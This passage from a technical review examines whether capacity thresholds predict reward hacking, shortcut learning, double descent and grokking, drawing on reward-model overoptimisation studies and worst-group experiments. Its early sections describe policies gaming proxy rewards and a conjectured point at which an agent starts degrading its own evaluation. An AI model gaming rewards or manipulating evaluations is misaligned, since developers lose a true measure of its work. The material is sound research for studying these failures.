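Normally distributed random errors in the proxy would not make the true reward fall. Suppose the proxy is the sum of the true reward and independent noise, which are both normally distributed with the same variance. On average, half of any gain in the proxy is then real, so the true reward rises half as fast as the proxy. Noise with a different distribution might make the true reward fall, but according to the paper, most of the fall probably comes from answers unlike those in the reward model's training data.

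If so, fresh data should delay the peak. The paper considers splitting reinforcement learning into k rounds, with a new reward model trained on new comparisons in each. If α and β stay constant and the distances d add up across rounds, the curve becomes

R(d) = d(α − β log d + β log k).

Its peak is k times as far out in d as before, even though no model has become larger.

A threshold in nats for one optimisation method does not apply to another. Reinforcement learning diverged far more from the starting policy than best-of-n sampling did to reach a similar reward. The paper's explanation is that best-of-n sampling searches close to the starting policy, whereas each step of reinforcement learning changes the policy produced by the previous step.

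Reward models also had a data threshold. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, models of every size did little better than chance. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons did not help, but training once on 8,000 did. Larger models did not need substantially less data to pass the threshold. The paper's caveat about conflicting internal findings applies to this result, not to its finding that policies of two sizes peaked at almost the same divergence.

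### Later tests of the curves

A more recent experiment found that policy size can matter. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, 2026) trained policies to write stories, using reward models that choose the better of two stories. A separate model with 32 billion parameters gave the reference score. When the reward model reasoned before choosing, the reference score peaked near training step 130 for a policy with 8 billion parameters and near step 320 for one with 4 billion. For two smaller policies, it peaked near the end of the run, at about step 460.

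This does not directly contradict the 2022 result, which located the peak by divergence rather than by training steps. A larger policy might reach the same divergence in fewer steps. The pattern also depended on whether the reward model reasoned before choosing. When it did not, larger policies reached higher reference scores, and the best runs peaked after step 400.

Larger reward models generally trained better policies, as in 2022. But a reward model's accuracy poorly predicted how well it would withstand optimisation. The reasoning reward models agreed with the reference more often on a fixed set of human-written stories, yet policies trained with them reached a lower peak in seven of eight matched comparisons. Raychev and colleagues also trained the two kinds of reward model differently, so reasoning itself may not be the cause of the lower peaks.

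Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, calculate how much pressure a given amount of preference data can support. In their model, the true rewards of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and a share p of all answers is relevant to any one prompt. The reward model learns from M comparisons, and the policy may diverge from its starting point by at most K nats. The average gain in true reward is then at most

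σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The second limit arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt. The policy has no information about the rest, so it can do no better than choose the best of those 2pM. The expected maximum of 2pM normal draws grows only as the square root of log(2pM).

If p is 0.01, for example, the two limits are equal at 5.3 nats with 10,000 comparisons and at 9.9 nats with a million, so a hundred times as much data less than doubles the useful divergence.

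This limit caps the true reward but does not imply that it falls with further optimisation. To show that the limit is nearly attainable, Aouad and colleagues construct a case in which the proxy is the best possible estimate of the true reward from the data. Optimising this proxy harder eventually stops helping, but it never lowers the average true reward. That average can fall only if the proxy is worse than this best estimate.

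Their experiments varied M from 600 to 300,000. For a reward model with 0.6 billion parameters, the highest true reward from best-of-n sampling closely followed the square root of log M (R² = 0.992). Log M fitted almost as well (R² = 0.990), so the results support slow growth with data more strongly than they support the exact formula. Reward models with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters followed the same pattern.

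### A conjectured threshold in capability

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* borrows a model from economics in which an employee neglects the parts of a job that the employer cannot measure. The agent has a limited amount of effort B to divide among several qualities of its work, only some of which affect its evaluation. Effort on each quality has diminishing returns. The agent gives some weight to what its designers want and some to the evaluation.

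The paper proves that such an agent puts too little effort into the qualities that the evaluation doesn't measure. Suppose two qualities are equally important, and each equals the square root of the effort spent on it. If the agent gives the unmeasured quality half the weight of the measured one, it will spend 20 percent of its effort on the unmeasured quality instead of the optimal 50 percent. These shares are the same for every B, so this kind of gaming doesn't begin at any threshold.

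The paper conjectures that an agent that can also spend effort making its work harder to evaluate starts to do so only above the critical level B*.

When B is small, an extra unit of ordinary work is worth more than any gain from manipulation. As B grows, diminishing returns make an extra unit of ordinary work less valuable, and the paper assumes that manipulation becomes more valuable, so at some point the two must be equal. As a simplified example, suppose an agent puts effort m into manipulation and chooses m to maximise √(B − m) + 0.1m. The agent starts to manipulate the evaluation at B = 25, and at B = 100 it devotes 75 units to manipulation.

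The argument shows that the two values cross at least once, but not that they cross only once, so an agent might start manipulating, stop, and start again as B increases. The paper also assumes that the evaluation does not cover more of the agent's work as the agent becomes more capable.

A second conjecture is that, just above B*, a more capable agent may produce worse results for its designers. In both conjectures, capability means available effort rather than network size. Giving the same network more time on a task could push it past B* without changing how many labels it can memorise.

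### Can capacity predict these thresholds?

| Threshold | What increases | What happens at the critical point |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptron capacity | Random examples per weight | The network can no longer fit every label |
| Stopping rule of Karwowski and colleagues | Distance along the training path | The true reward is no longer certain to rise |
| Best-of-n peak | Number of answers, n | Losses among top-scoring answers outweigh other gains |
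| Fitted peak in reinforcement learning | Divergence from the starting policy | The true reward starts to fall |
| Data limit of Aouad and colleagues | Divergence, for a given number of comparisons | More pressure brings no further gain |
| Conjectured B* | Available effort | Degrading the evaluation becomes worthwhile |

A network past its capacity threshold makes mistakes on its training data, and developers can see those mistakes. But after the true reward peaks, the proxy keeps rising, so training appears to be going well. Developers can detect the peak only if they have a measure of the true reward other than the proxy.

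Converting a capacity threshold into a peak in true reward requires assuming that the reward model's load determines its errors. The 2022 experiments give little support for this. Each reward model was trained on 90,000 comparisons, which is 0.03 comparisons per parameter for the smallest and 0.00003 for the largest. If these networks can store anything like the perceptron's two labels per weight, all of them were far below capacity, yet their peaks differed. The threshold at about 2,000 comparisons does not look like a capacity limit either, because it hardly changed as the number of parameters grew a thousandfold.

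We would also need to know where the errors are. A reward model can be accurate on average and still badly misjudge the few answers that optimisation selects. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* found weak evidence that reward models with the same average loss on held-out data withstand optimisation equally well. Results from Raychev and colleagues suggest that this does not hold across different kinds of reward model.

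Converting even a correct forecast in nats into the training step at which hacking begins also requires knowing how quickly the policy moves away from its starting point, which depends on the training method and its settings. In the 2022 experiments, divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps when it was not penalised.

The capacity of the policy network could also matter. A small network may be unable to represent a profitable hack that a larger one can carry out, which might explain the abrupt shifts that Pan and colleagues observed. In the two-coordinate example, a network that could not raise y above 0.5 would never reach the part of the path where the true reward falls. But the critical size would depend on how complex the hack is. Random-label capacity could predict that size only if carrying out the hack took as much capacity as memorising some known number of random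 labels.

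## Double descent and errors caused by shortcuts

The peak claim is that the risk of gaming is highest near a capacity threshold. In supervised learning, error on new data often rises as a model approaches one such threshold, the interpolation threshold, and falls again beyond it. Errors caused by shortcuts need not follow the same curve. To test whether they do, several groups have trained classifiers of many sizes on data that contain a known shortcut.

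### The double descent curve

Statistics textbooks describe error on new data as a U-shaped curve, because a model with too few parameters misses real patterns and one with too many fits accidents of the training data. In *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) extended the curve past the point where a model fits every training example. They trained models with a first layer of random, fixed features on 10,000 pictures of handwritten digits. As they added features, error on new digits fell and then climbed to a peak at 10,000 features, where the model had just enough features to fit the training set and could no longer classify new digits. With more features, the error fell again, to below its earlier minimum. They called this pattern double descent and also found it in small neural networks and ensembles of decision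 trees.

Linear regression shows why the peak occurs at the threshold. Suppose that each label is a weighted sum of p independent, normally distributed variables plus noise of variance σ², and that the model learns the p weights from n examples. When many settings of the weights fit equally well, it takes the one with the smallest weights. Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019), in *Two models of double descent for weak features*, derive the exact error. The part due to noise, called the variance, is

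σ² p/(n − p − 1) if p ≤ n − 2, and σ² n/(p − n − 1) if p ≥ n + 2.

Above the threshold, there is also a bias of B(1 − n/p), where B is the sum of the squared true weights, because n examples cannot determine more than n weights. With 100 examples and σ² = 1, the formulas give the following values.

| Parameters, p | Variance | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 90 | 10 | 0 |
| 100 | infinite | 0 |
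| 110 | 11 | 0.09 B |
| 1,000 | 0.11 | 0.90 B |

With 50 parameters, the model has two examples per parameter, and much of the noise averages out. With 100, exactly one setting of the weights fits the data, including the noise. Some combination of the variables hardly varies among the 100 examples, so fitting the noise along it takes very large weights. New inputs vary more along that combination, so these weights produce large prediction errors. With 1,000 parameters, many settings fit the data exactly, and the one with the smallest weights overall spreads the adjustment needed to fit the noise across many variables.

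A smaller model can have lower total error than the largest one, even when the largest has low variance. If B = 10, the total error is about 1 with 50 parameters and 9.1 with 1,000. The second descent goes lower than the first only if the extra parameters add information that the smaller model lacked.

This peak requires noise or something that acts like it. If σ² = 0 and the model includes every relevant variable, the variance is zero at every size. But when the model omits relevant variables, their squared weights add to σ² in the formulas, so a peak can appear even in noise-free data. The peak does not require a shortcut. The variables in this example are independent, so none can stand in for another, and the extra errors at the peak do not follow an alternative rule.

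The peak also depends on how the model is fitted. In *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019) prove that, for large samples of such data, regression with a well-chosen penalty on large weights has lower error than the unpenalised fit at every model size. If B = 1, the best penalty reduces the error at 100 parameters from infinity to about 0.62.

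### Double descent in deep networks

In *Deep Double Descent* (2019), Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues found the same curve in image classifiers and translation models. They describe a training procedure by its effective model complexity, the largest number of examples on which it reaches an average training error close to zero. They expect trouble when this number is close to the size of the training set.

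They linked the peak to the threshold by showing that the two move together. Adding wrong labels, adding training examples or randomly altering the images during training all raised the model size needed to fit the data, and each time the peak moved to larger models. More data could therefore worsen performance. Some translation models did worse with 18,000 training examples than with 4,000 because the larger dataset brought them closer to the threshold.

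Training time also matters because longer training lets the same network fit more examples. With wrong labels in the data, a large network's error fell, rose as the network began to fit every example, and then fell again. Wrong labels made all these peaks stronger. Without them, error still peaked on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, but only levelled off on the ten-class CIFAR-10.

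Unlike the random-label capacity of the solvable models, effective model complexity depends on the real labels and on the length of training, and researchers measure it by training the network. Nakkiran and colleagues had no principled way to decide what training error counts as "close to zero", or to predict how wide the critical region around the peak would be. So even for ordinary test error, they could not calculate the location of the peak from the network's design.

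The peak also doesn't usually appear at large scale. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) notes that studies of language models and vision transformers across many sizes generally do not show it, possibly because early stopping and similar practices suppress it. Some datasets are also so large that many models have too few parameters to reach the threshold. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues estimated in 2018 that fitting ImageNet, which has about a million images in a thousand classes, might take a billion parameters, more than many image classifiers had at the time.

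### When larger models rely more on a shortcut

A model that relies on a shortcut can have low average error, because the shortcut works for most examples. Researchers therefore group the data by label and shortcut feature and report the worst-group error, the highest error in any group. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, by Shiori Sagawa and colleagues, measured how this error changes with model size on two image datasets.

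Waterbirds is a dataset of bird photographs pasted onto new backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and the shortcut is the background, which usually matches the bird. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. In CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, the task is to tell blond hair from other colours, and the shortcut is gender. Of the 162,770 training images, 1,387 show blond men.

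Sagawa and colleagues used a reweighted objective, which divides each example's loss by its group's share of the data so that all groups contribute equally to the total. A waterbird on land counts about 86 times as much as it would in a plain average, so the mistakes a model makes by following the background greatly increase its loss.

On CelebA they trained a convolutional network and increased its width from 1 to 96. On Waterbirds they passed features from a pretrained network through a random layer and trained a classifier on the resulting random features, varying their number from 1 to 10,000. They also built a simulation with 3,000 examples, 90 percent of which agreed with the shortcut.

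In all three cases, larger models had lower average error and higher worst-group error. The last column of the table gives results for ordinary training, which weights every example equally.

| Data | Best worst-group error, reweighted | Models that fit every training example, reweighted | Ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 25.6% (width 1) | over 60% | over 50% at every size |
| Waterbirds | 26.6% (90 features) | 42.4% at best | about 44% |
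| Simulation | 28.5% | about 55% | over 48% at every size |

The best models in the second column did not fit all their training data. The smallest CelebA network got 12.4 percent of its worst training group wrong, and the Waterbirds model with 90 features got 17.7 percent wrong. The largest models made no mistakes on the rare groups in training because they had memorised those examples, but they used the shortcut for everything else and so failed on new examples from the same groups.

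When Sagawa and colleagues replaced the shortcut in the simulation with noise, a large model had the lowest worst-group error. The harm from increasing model size therefore depended on the shortcut.

### Why training favours the shortcut

A large model could in principle learn the rule and memorise the examples it gets wrong. Sagawa and colleagues argue that training instead favours the solution that requires memorising the fewest examples.

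In the simulation, the core feature consists of 100 noisy measurements of the label. Even their average has the wrong sign 16 percent of the time, so a model that uses only the core feature must memorise about 480 of the 3,000 examples. The spurious feature is much less noisy, and a model that uses only this shortcut must memorise just the 300 exceptions to it. If half the examples were exceptions, a model using the shortcut would have to memorise 1,500 examples, more than a model using the core feature.

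This count reflects the two properties of the data that control the effect: the share of examples that agree with the shortcut, and how much less noisy the spurious feature is than the core feature. When the groups were equal in size, larger models did better on the worst group. When the spurious feature was noisier than the core feature, larger models did no worse than small ones.

Sagawa and colleagues make the argument precise for a linear classifier with a core feature, a spurious feature (the shortcut) and N noise features that the model can use to memorise individual examples. Each memorised example adds to the squared size of the weights, which therefore grows with the number of exceptions to the shortcut if the model uses only the shortcut, and with the size of the whole dataset if it uses only the core feature.

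Once the classifier can separate all the training examples, gradient descent on the unpenalised logistic loss approaches the separating solution with the smallest weights. The group weights no longer affect this solution, because they multiply losses that all approach zero. This explains why the large reweighted models in the table ended up with about the same results as ordinary training.

They prove that if at least 2,000 of every 2,001 examples agree with the shortcut, and some further conditions on noise hold, the worst-group error is at least two thirds for every large enough N. A comparable model with no noise features stays below one quarter. The theorem establishes that the change happens but doesn't predict where, because it doesn't specify how large N must be.

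Two remedies support this explanation. The first was to discard data until all groups were the same size. This left only 3.4 percent of CelebA and 4.6 percent of Waterbirds, yet larger models then had lower average and worst-group error. On CelebA, a large network trained this way reached a worst-group error of 15.1 percent, compared with 25.6 percent for the best reweighted network. The second was to add a strong penalty on large weights when training with reweighting. The penalty stopped large models from fitting every example and lowered their worst-group error, although a small network still did best on CelebA.

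### Ordinary training and pretrained models

Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*. They varied the depth and width of several kinds of image network and of BERT, a language model, and found that larger models never did clearly worse on the worst group. Among models that started from pretrained weights, larger ones did better on Waterbirds and on MultiNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another, but size made little difference on two CelebA tasks. Among models that started from random weights, size made little difference on any of the tasks.

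Pham and colleagues used ordinary training throughout, which largely resolves the conflict. Ordinary training does little to discourage the shortcut, even in a small model, because the exceptions hardly affect the average loss. Accordingly, the last column of the table above shows high worst-group error at every size. Reweighting makes small models avoid the shortcut, but larger models lose that benefit once they can memorise the exceptions.

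The baseline in the Pham experiments was therefore poor. In their comparison, ordinary training had worst-group errors of about 61 percent on Waterbirds and 42 percent on the CelebA hair-colour task, compared with published results of 15 and 12 percent for a method that directly minimises the worst group's loss. A finding that increasing model size "does not hurt" means less when the small models already rely heavily on the shortcut.

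The other difference is pretraining, which gives a network features of birds and sentences before it sees the biased data. Larger networks may learn better features during pretraining. By the memorisation argument, better core features leave fewer examples for a rule-following model to memorise. This would explain why size helped pretrained networks but not those trained from scratch, although Pham and colleagues did not test this explanation.

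LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) tested a third kind of training in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, balancing the classes, for example by using as many waterbirds as landbirds, without using information about backgrounds. They fine-tuned pretrained models with 3.4 million to 101 million parameters and recorded the size at which each series first fitted all its training data.

With a suitable balancing method, larger models generally did better on the worst group, by up to 12 percentage points among models that fitted all their training data and up to 40 among those that did not. On Waterbirds and CelebA, the improvement continued well past the interpolation threshold. On CivilComments, a set of online comments labelled as toxic or not, worst-group accuracy declined slightly after the threshold. With no balancing or an unsuitable method, larger models did no better and sometimes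 did worse.

The method of balancing also affected models of a fixed size. When LaBonte and colleagues balanced CelebA and CivilComments by showing the rarer class more often, worst-group accuracy collapsed as training continued. They think the model overfitted the few minority examples it saw repeatedly. A developer who tracked only model size would have missed this failure.

More recent results follow the same pattern. *A^2* (2026) reports Waterbirds results for classifiers built on four sizes of DINOv2, a pretrained image model. Worst-group error falls from 27.3 percent with 21 million parameters to 16.0 percent with 86 million, 10.7 percent with 300 million and 7.2 percent with 1.1 billion. Factors other than size also matter, because a classifier built on OpenCLIP, a differently pretrained model, has an error of 30.8 percent even though its network is in the same "large" class as the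 300-million-parameter DINOv2.

Size helps less consistently elsewhere. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) compares pretrained image networks with 101 and 152 layers under ordinary training. The deeper network has a lower worst-group error on Waterbirds (27.8 percent against 31.3) but a higher one on CelebA (52.6 against 51.1) and on the chest X-rays of CheXpert (75.4 against 71.2). Each figure averages three runs, and most of the differences are no larger than the variation between runs. The deeper network has slightly higher average accuracy on all three datasets, so average accuracy does not reflect the mixed worst-group results.

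### A plateau instead of a peak

None of these experiments showed shortcut errors peaking at the interpolation threshold and then falling. Under reweighting, worst-group error rises as the model becomes able to fit all the training data, then stays high. In networks trained from scratch in the ordinary way, worst-group error is high at every size. In pretrained networks it often falls with size, but it can also stay flat or rise, as it did on CheXpert and in some of the experiments without suitable class balancing. A sweep over five or six sizes could miss a narrow peak, but Sagawa and colleagues tested many more sizes, and the error in their simulation levelled off near 55 percent.

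The plateau makes sense because the two kinds of error have different causes. Far beyond the threshold, a model can fit noise with small weights that barely affect its other predictions, so the errors behind double descent fade. The same ability lets the model memorise exceptions to the shortcut while still relying on it, so the errors it causes remain.

The rise in worst-group error under reweighting is the closest match to the step a forecaster would want, but random-label capacity would have predicted it at far too large a model size. The Waterbirds classifier has one weight per random feature, so at two examples per weight it could fit random labels for all 4,795 images with about 2,400 features. Its worst-group error was lowest at 90 features, roughly 27 times fewer.

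Noise can also make a model switch suddenly to the shortcut while its size stays fixed. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) analyses models trained on automatically edited images, where a faulty edit sometimes changes the object but keeps the old label. A simple version has two weights, c for the core feature and s for a shortcut. If both features always agree with the label, a fit with a margin of 1 requires c + s ≥ 1, and the smallest such weights are c = s = 1/2. Adding one example whose core feature has the wrong sign also requires s − c ≥ 1. The smallest weights then become c = 0 and s = 1, so the model ignores the core feature.

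In one of Alavi's simulations, a single bad example among 1,000 reduced worst-group accuracy to zero after 873 training steps, just when the model first fitted that example and reached zero training error. The result is fragile, since one genuine exception to the shortcut would restore some weight on the core feature. A penalty on large weights also lets the model tolerate some bad examples. Although the drop coincides with zero training error, its timing depends on the training run and on one faulty label, and capacity calculations include neither.

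### Reward models and reinforcement learning

All the experiments so far in this section used fixed, labelled datasets. A reward model also learns from a fixed dataset, made up of people's comparisons between answers, and people often disagree about these comparisons. The conditions for double descent are therefore present, and a reward model that can only just fit its comparisons might make unusually large errors that a policy could exploit.

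The 2022 experiments on reward model overoptimization measured a form of gaming across reward models of different sizes and found no peak at an intermediate size. But all of those reward models had far more parameters than there were training comparisons, so the experiments could easily have missed a peak. Testing for one would require much smaller reward models or many more comparisons, along with a record of training error at each size.

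In reinforcement learning, an agent often estimates how much future reward each situation will bring. If it uses a linear model, it faces a regression problem much like the one above, and its estimates could be worst when the model has about as many weights as there are distinct situations to learn from. However, the number of distinct situations changes during training because the agent visits different ones as its policy changes, so the threshold would move too.

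Such a peak would also look different from gaming. Scattered errors in an agent's estimates should lower both its proxy reward and its true reward, whereas gaming raises the proxy reward and lowers the true one. The abrupt shifts that Pan and colleagues found as policy networks grew look like gaming rather than scattered errors. Pan and colleagues did not measure how much each network could fit, so it is unknown whether any of the shifts coincided with an interpolation threshold.

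## Measured memory capacity in transformers and the onset of memorisation

Theory gives only rough bounds on how much a transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, can memorise. Researchers therefore measure the limit by training transformers on random data and counting the bits they store. They can then test a forecast based on capacity by checking whether a model starts to memorise its training data once it is large enough to do so.

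### Counting stored bits

Suppose that each training example has one of V labels, all equally likely. Writing down a label takes log₂ V bits. For someone who can consult the trained network, it takes only −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct label. Summed over the training examples, the network has therefore stored

M = Σ [log₂ V + log₂ p] bits.

With 115 possible labels, each label carries 6.85 bits. A network that gives the correct label a probability of one half has stored 5.85 of those bits, and one that gives every label the same probability has stored none. The labels are random, so all the stored information is memorised. As the dataset grows, M rises to a maximum, which is the network's capacity.

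Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, applied this method to GPT-style models with roughly 100,000 to 20 million parameters. They trained the models on sequences of 64 random tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each sequence carried 64 × 11 = 704 bits. The models memorised small datasets completely. On larger ones, the number of stored bits levelled off at about 3.6 per parameter, compared with two per weight for a perceptron at its capacity threshold. Storing each weight in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter. These measurements are lower bounds, because training may not find the weights that store the most.

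Morris and colleagues then trained models on web text, which models can also predict by learning general patterns. To isolate memorisation, they counted only the information about the training text that a stronger reference model lacked. This quantity rose with dataset size until the model reached its capacity, then fell. Error on new text rose as the dataset approached capacity and dropped quickly beyond it, which is a form of double descent. The way models learned from real text therefore changed around the capacity measured on random tokens, possibly because a model that cannot store every example separately has to find what the examples share.

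Large language models are far beyond this point during pretraining. Morris and colleagues cite a model with 8 billion parameters whose training text takes up about 7 terabytes. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could store 3.6 gigabytes, about 1/2,000 of that text. In later training on smaller datasets, the amount of data is more likely to be near or below the model's capacity.

### Why estimates of capacity differ

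Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, measured only 0.785 bits per parameter in transformers that predict one label from four tokens. They do not explain the gap, but their procedure differed from that of Morris and colleagues. Their networks had about 5,500 to 21,000 parameters and received at most 95,000 updates, compared with a million in the earlier experiments. They also used strong weight decay, which shrinks the weights throughout training, and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network. They mention an earlier value of 2.16 for the same constant, which suggests that the estimate depends heavily on procedure.

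Shorter training alone can halve a model's measured capacity. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work by Allen-Zhu and Li in which language models stored 2 bits per parameter after seeing each fact 1,000 times, but only 1 bit after 100 times. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured adapters, small sets of extra weights that developers train while leaving the rest of a model fixed. An adapter for one model stored about 2 bits per parameter. On the largest datasets, measured storage for several other models' adapters was zero after 16,000 steps, because they had learned the overall statistics of the random tokens but no individual sequence.

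Capacity may not be proportional to the number of parameters. Basareh and colleagues tuned the training settings for each dataset and looked for the narrowest one-layer transformer that could memorise it. As the number of facts rose from 45 to 49,920, the width needed grew only logarithmically. However, their parameter count leaves out the embedding table, which stores a vector for every entity and relation and grows with the dataset. Including it would bring the relationship between capacity and parameter count closer to proportional.

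General knowledge also takes up space in a working language model. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) argues that this, together with regularisation, leaves orders of magnitude less room for random facts than the parameter count suggests. A forecast for a given model would therefore need a capacity measured under that model's training conditions.

### Grokking and the critical dataset size

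Some networks memorise their training data and learn the underlying rule much later, a pattern known as grokking. The standard example is modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around at a fixed value, like hours on a clock. A network trained on some of the sums (a + b) mod 113 may get all of those right while failing on the rest. If training continues, its accuracy on the unseen sums can rise to 100 percent.

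*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) attributes grokking to competition between two circuits, or internal mechanisms, that both fit the training data. One memorises the data and the other applies the underlying rule. Weight decay, which penalises large weights, favours the more efficient circuit, meaning the one that can give equally confident answers with smaller weights. Grokking occurs when the memorising circuit forms faster but the rule circuit is more efficient. After memorising the data, the network can still reduce the penalty by relying more on the rule.

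Memorising more examples requires larger weights, while the weights needed for the rule stay the same size. Varma and colleagues therefore predicted a critical dataset size at which the memorising and rule-based circuits are equally efficient. They tested this by further training a network that had learned the rule, using fewer examples. Below a certain number of examples, its accuracy on unseen sums fell to almost zero. As predicted, this number was the same for every strength of weight decay. Near the critical size, at least 6 of 200 runs ended with a mixture of the two circuits. The theory is incomplete, because networks sometimes grok without weight decay.

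Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities*, added model size to the analysis. Larger models can memorise more and need fewer examples to learn the rule. A transformer of width 32 needed about 4,000 sums to generalise almost perfectly, and one of width 64 needed about 3,000. In the paper's account, a model groks when its dataset is above the critical size but small enough to memorise. Other training data can shift these boundaries considerably. When Huang and colleagues mixed in a separate set of facts to memorise, the model had to be about 1,570 times as large before it began to learn addition.

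Training settings also affect whether grokking happens within a given budget. In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026), the share of runs that grokked was 20 percent without weight decay, 27 percent at 0.01, 90 percent at 0.1 and zero at 1.0. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) finds that the transition happens when the weights reach a characteristic total size, which varies with weight decay and p. But *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports that a cutoff on a related measure early in training did not separate runs that later grokked from those that only memorised.

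### A direct test of a capacity forecast

Huang and colleagues' account suggests that delayed generalisation should begin once a model is large enough to memorise its training set. Song and Ye tested this on modular division, where a/b is the number that gives a when multiplied by b, modulo a prime p. With p = 7, 3/5 = 2, because 5 × 2 = 10, which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7. They used ten primes from 97 to 139, trained on half of all possible problems, and varied the width of a two-layer transformer, with ten runs at each size. They defined onset as the smallest size at which every run fitted 99 percent of the training problems before it solved 98 percent of the unseen ones.

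The forecast put the onset at too small a model size. At p = 107, the training set has 5,671 problems. With random labels, these would carry about 38,400 bits, and storing them at 0.785 bits per parameter would take about 49,000 parameters. Yet a model with 137,000 parameters, about 2.8 times as many, still generalised without delay in at least one of its ten runs, learning the rule first even though it had enough capacity to memorise the training set. At 145,000 parameters, all ten runs showed a delay.

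Song and Ye then timed memorisation and generalisation separately. Memorisation time was the number of epochs (passes through the data) a model needed to fit a random dataset with the same number of bits. Generalisation time was the number of epochs it needed to solve 99 percent of the unseen division problems. Small models generalised faster than they memorised. Both times fell as models grew, but memorisation time fell more steeply, so beyond a certain size, models memorised faster than they generalised.

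The model size at the crossing had a rank correlation of 0.988 with the onset across the ten primes. Any quantity that increases with p would correlate highly here, but the crossing also predicted the onset better than p alone or capacity alone. The onset was consistently below the crossing, typically by 32 percent. This gap varied with the training settings and the task, and was typically 78 percent when weight decay was 0.01 and 59 percent for modular addition. The crossing would therefore need recalibration for each new setting.

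It is also more a diagnostic than a forecast, because finding it requires training models of many sizes on the task itself. Those runs supply both the generalisation time and the delay it is supposed to predict.

Song and Ye's criterion for onset is also lenient, because a delay of a single epoch counts. The shortest delays they list for models near the onset are only 1 to 5 epochs, much shorter than the delays grokking is known for. They measured training accuracy with dropout on and accuracy on unseen problems with it off. On random labels, turning dropout off made memorisation appear 2 to 14 times faster, so some models that seemed to generalise at once might show a delay if scored differently.

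### How memorisation time depends on capacity

Memorisation time depended mainly on the capacity fraction f, the number of bits in the dataset divided by the model's estimated capacity. For values of f from about 0.02 to 0.51, Song and Ye fitted the formula

T_mem ≈ 12.068 · exp(11.109 f) epochs.

At f = 0.1, the exponential is about 3.04, so memorisation takes about 37 epochs. At f = 0.5, it is about 258, so memorisation takes about 3,100 epochs. A model with a fifth of the capacity therefore takes about 85 times as long to memorise the same data. Memorisation slows down well before the dataset reaches the model's capacity, so a model with enough capacity can still fail to memorise the data within a fixed training budget.

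The formula probably underestimates the longest times, because the fit excludes 1,076 runs that did not finish within 5,000 epochs. When Song and Ye allowed more time, two runs at f = 0.49 took 10,416 and 11,724 epochs, about four times the 2,700 that the formula gives. At f = 0.56, neither of two runs finished in 30,000 epochs, although the formula gives about 6,000.

### The prediction for larger primes

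Song and Ye also used their results to predict what would happen with larger primes. They fitted a second curve for memorisation time, using only the higher capacity fractions, and a curve for generalisation time:

T_mem = 2.94 · exp(15.5 f) and T_gen = 8.02 × 10⁸ · p^(−0.452) · P^(−1.11),

where P is the number of parameters. A larger prime means more data and therefore slower memorisation at any given model size. Widening the model helps, but it speeds up generalisation too. According to the two formulas, memorisation stops being faster at any size once p exceeds about 168, with a 95 percent interval from 149 to 193. Beyond that prime, no model should grok in every run.

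The formulas predicted the general trend correctly. As p increased, fewer model sizes showed a delay in all ten runs, and at p = 193, 197 and 199 none of the tested sizes did. Simply extrapolating the earlier onsets would have predicted grokking at about 800,000 parameters for p = 197. The formulas also imply that a smaller training set should bring grokking back, and at p = 197 it returned when the share of problems used for training fell from 50 to 40 percent.

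The predicted limit of 168 was less accurate. Five combinations of prime and model size above it still grokked in every run: three at 173, one at 181 and one at 191. When Song and Ye measured the two times directly at six primes from 173 to 197, the average curves crossed at all six, although the formulas predicted no crossing. The apparent limit also depends on counting only models that had a delay in every run, which excluded one model at p = 197 that had a delay in eight of its ten runs.

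### When imbalanced data help a model leave a shortcut

Song and Ye's modular division task contains no shortcut. In *When Data Imbalance Helps*, Chou and Hoang (2026) studied how model size matters when there is one. Each input was a list of five integers from 0 to 19, and the label was whether their sum was odd or even. The shortcut was to check whether the largest number was odd or even.

They varied r, the share of training examples on which the shortcut gave the right answer. They then tested the models on 2,048 lists where the shortcut always gave the wrong answer, and counted a run as a success if its model ever got all of them right. The table gives the share of 30 runs that succeeded.

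| Model | r = 0.5 | r = 0.7 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, one attention head | 33% | 7% | 0% |
| One layer, two heads | 10% | 10% | 3% |
| Two layers, one head | 10% | 27% | 53% |
| Two layers, two heads | 0% | 43% | 77% |

With r = 0.9, one-layer models learned the shortcut and kept it. Two-layer models also learned the shortcut first, but most then switched to the rule. Chou and Hoang attribute this to what they call shortcut saturation, in which the exceptions dominate training once a model is confident about the ordinary examples. At r = 0.9, in models with two layers and two heads, the gradient from the exceptions eventually became about 17 times as large as the gradient from the ordinary examples. They think a second layer gives the model room to learn the rule, while in a single layer the rule and the shortcut compete for the same weights. They have not yet tested this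 by intervening on the mechanism.

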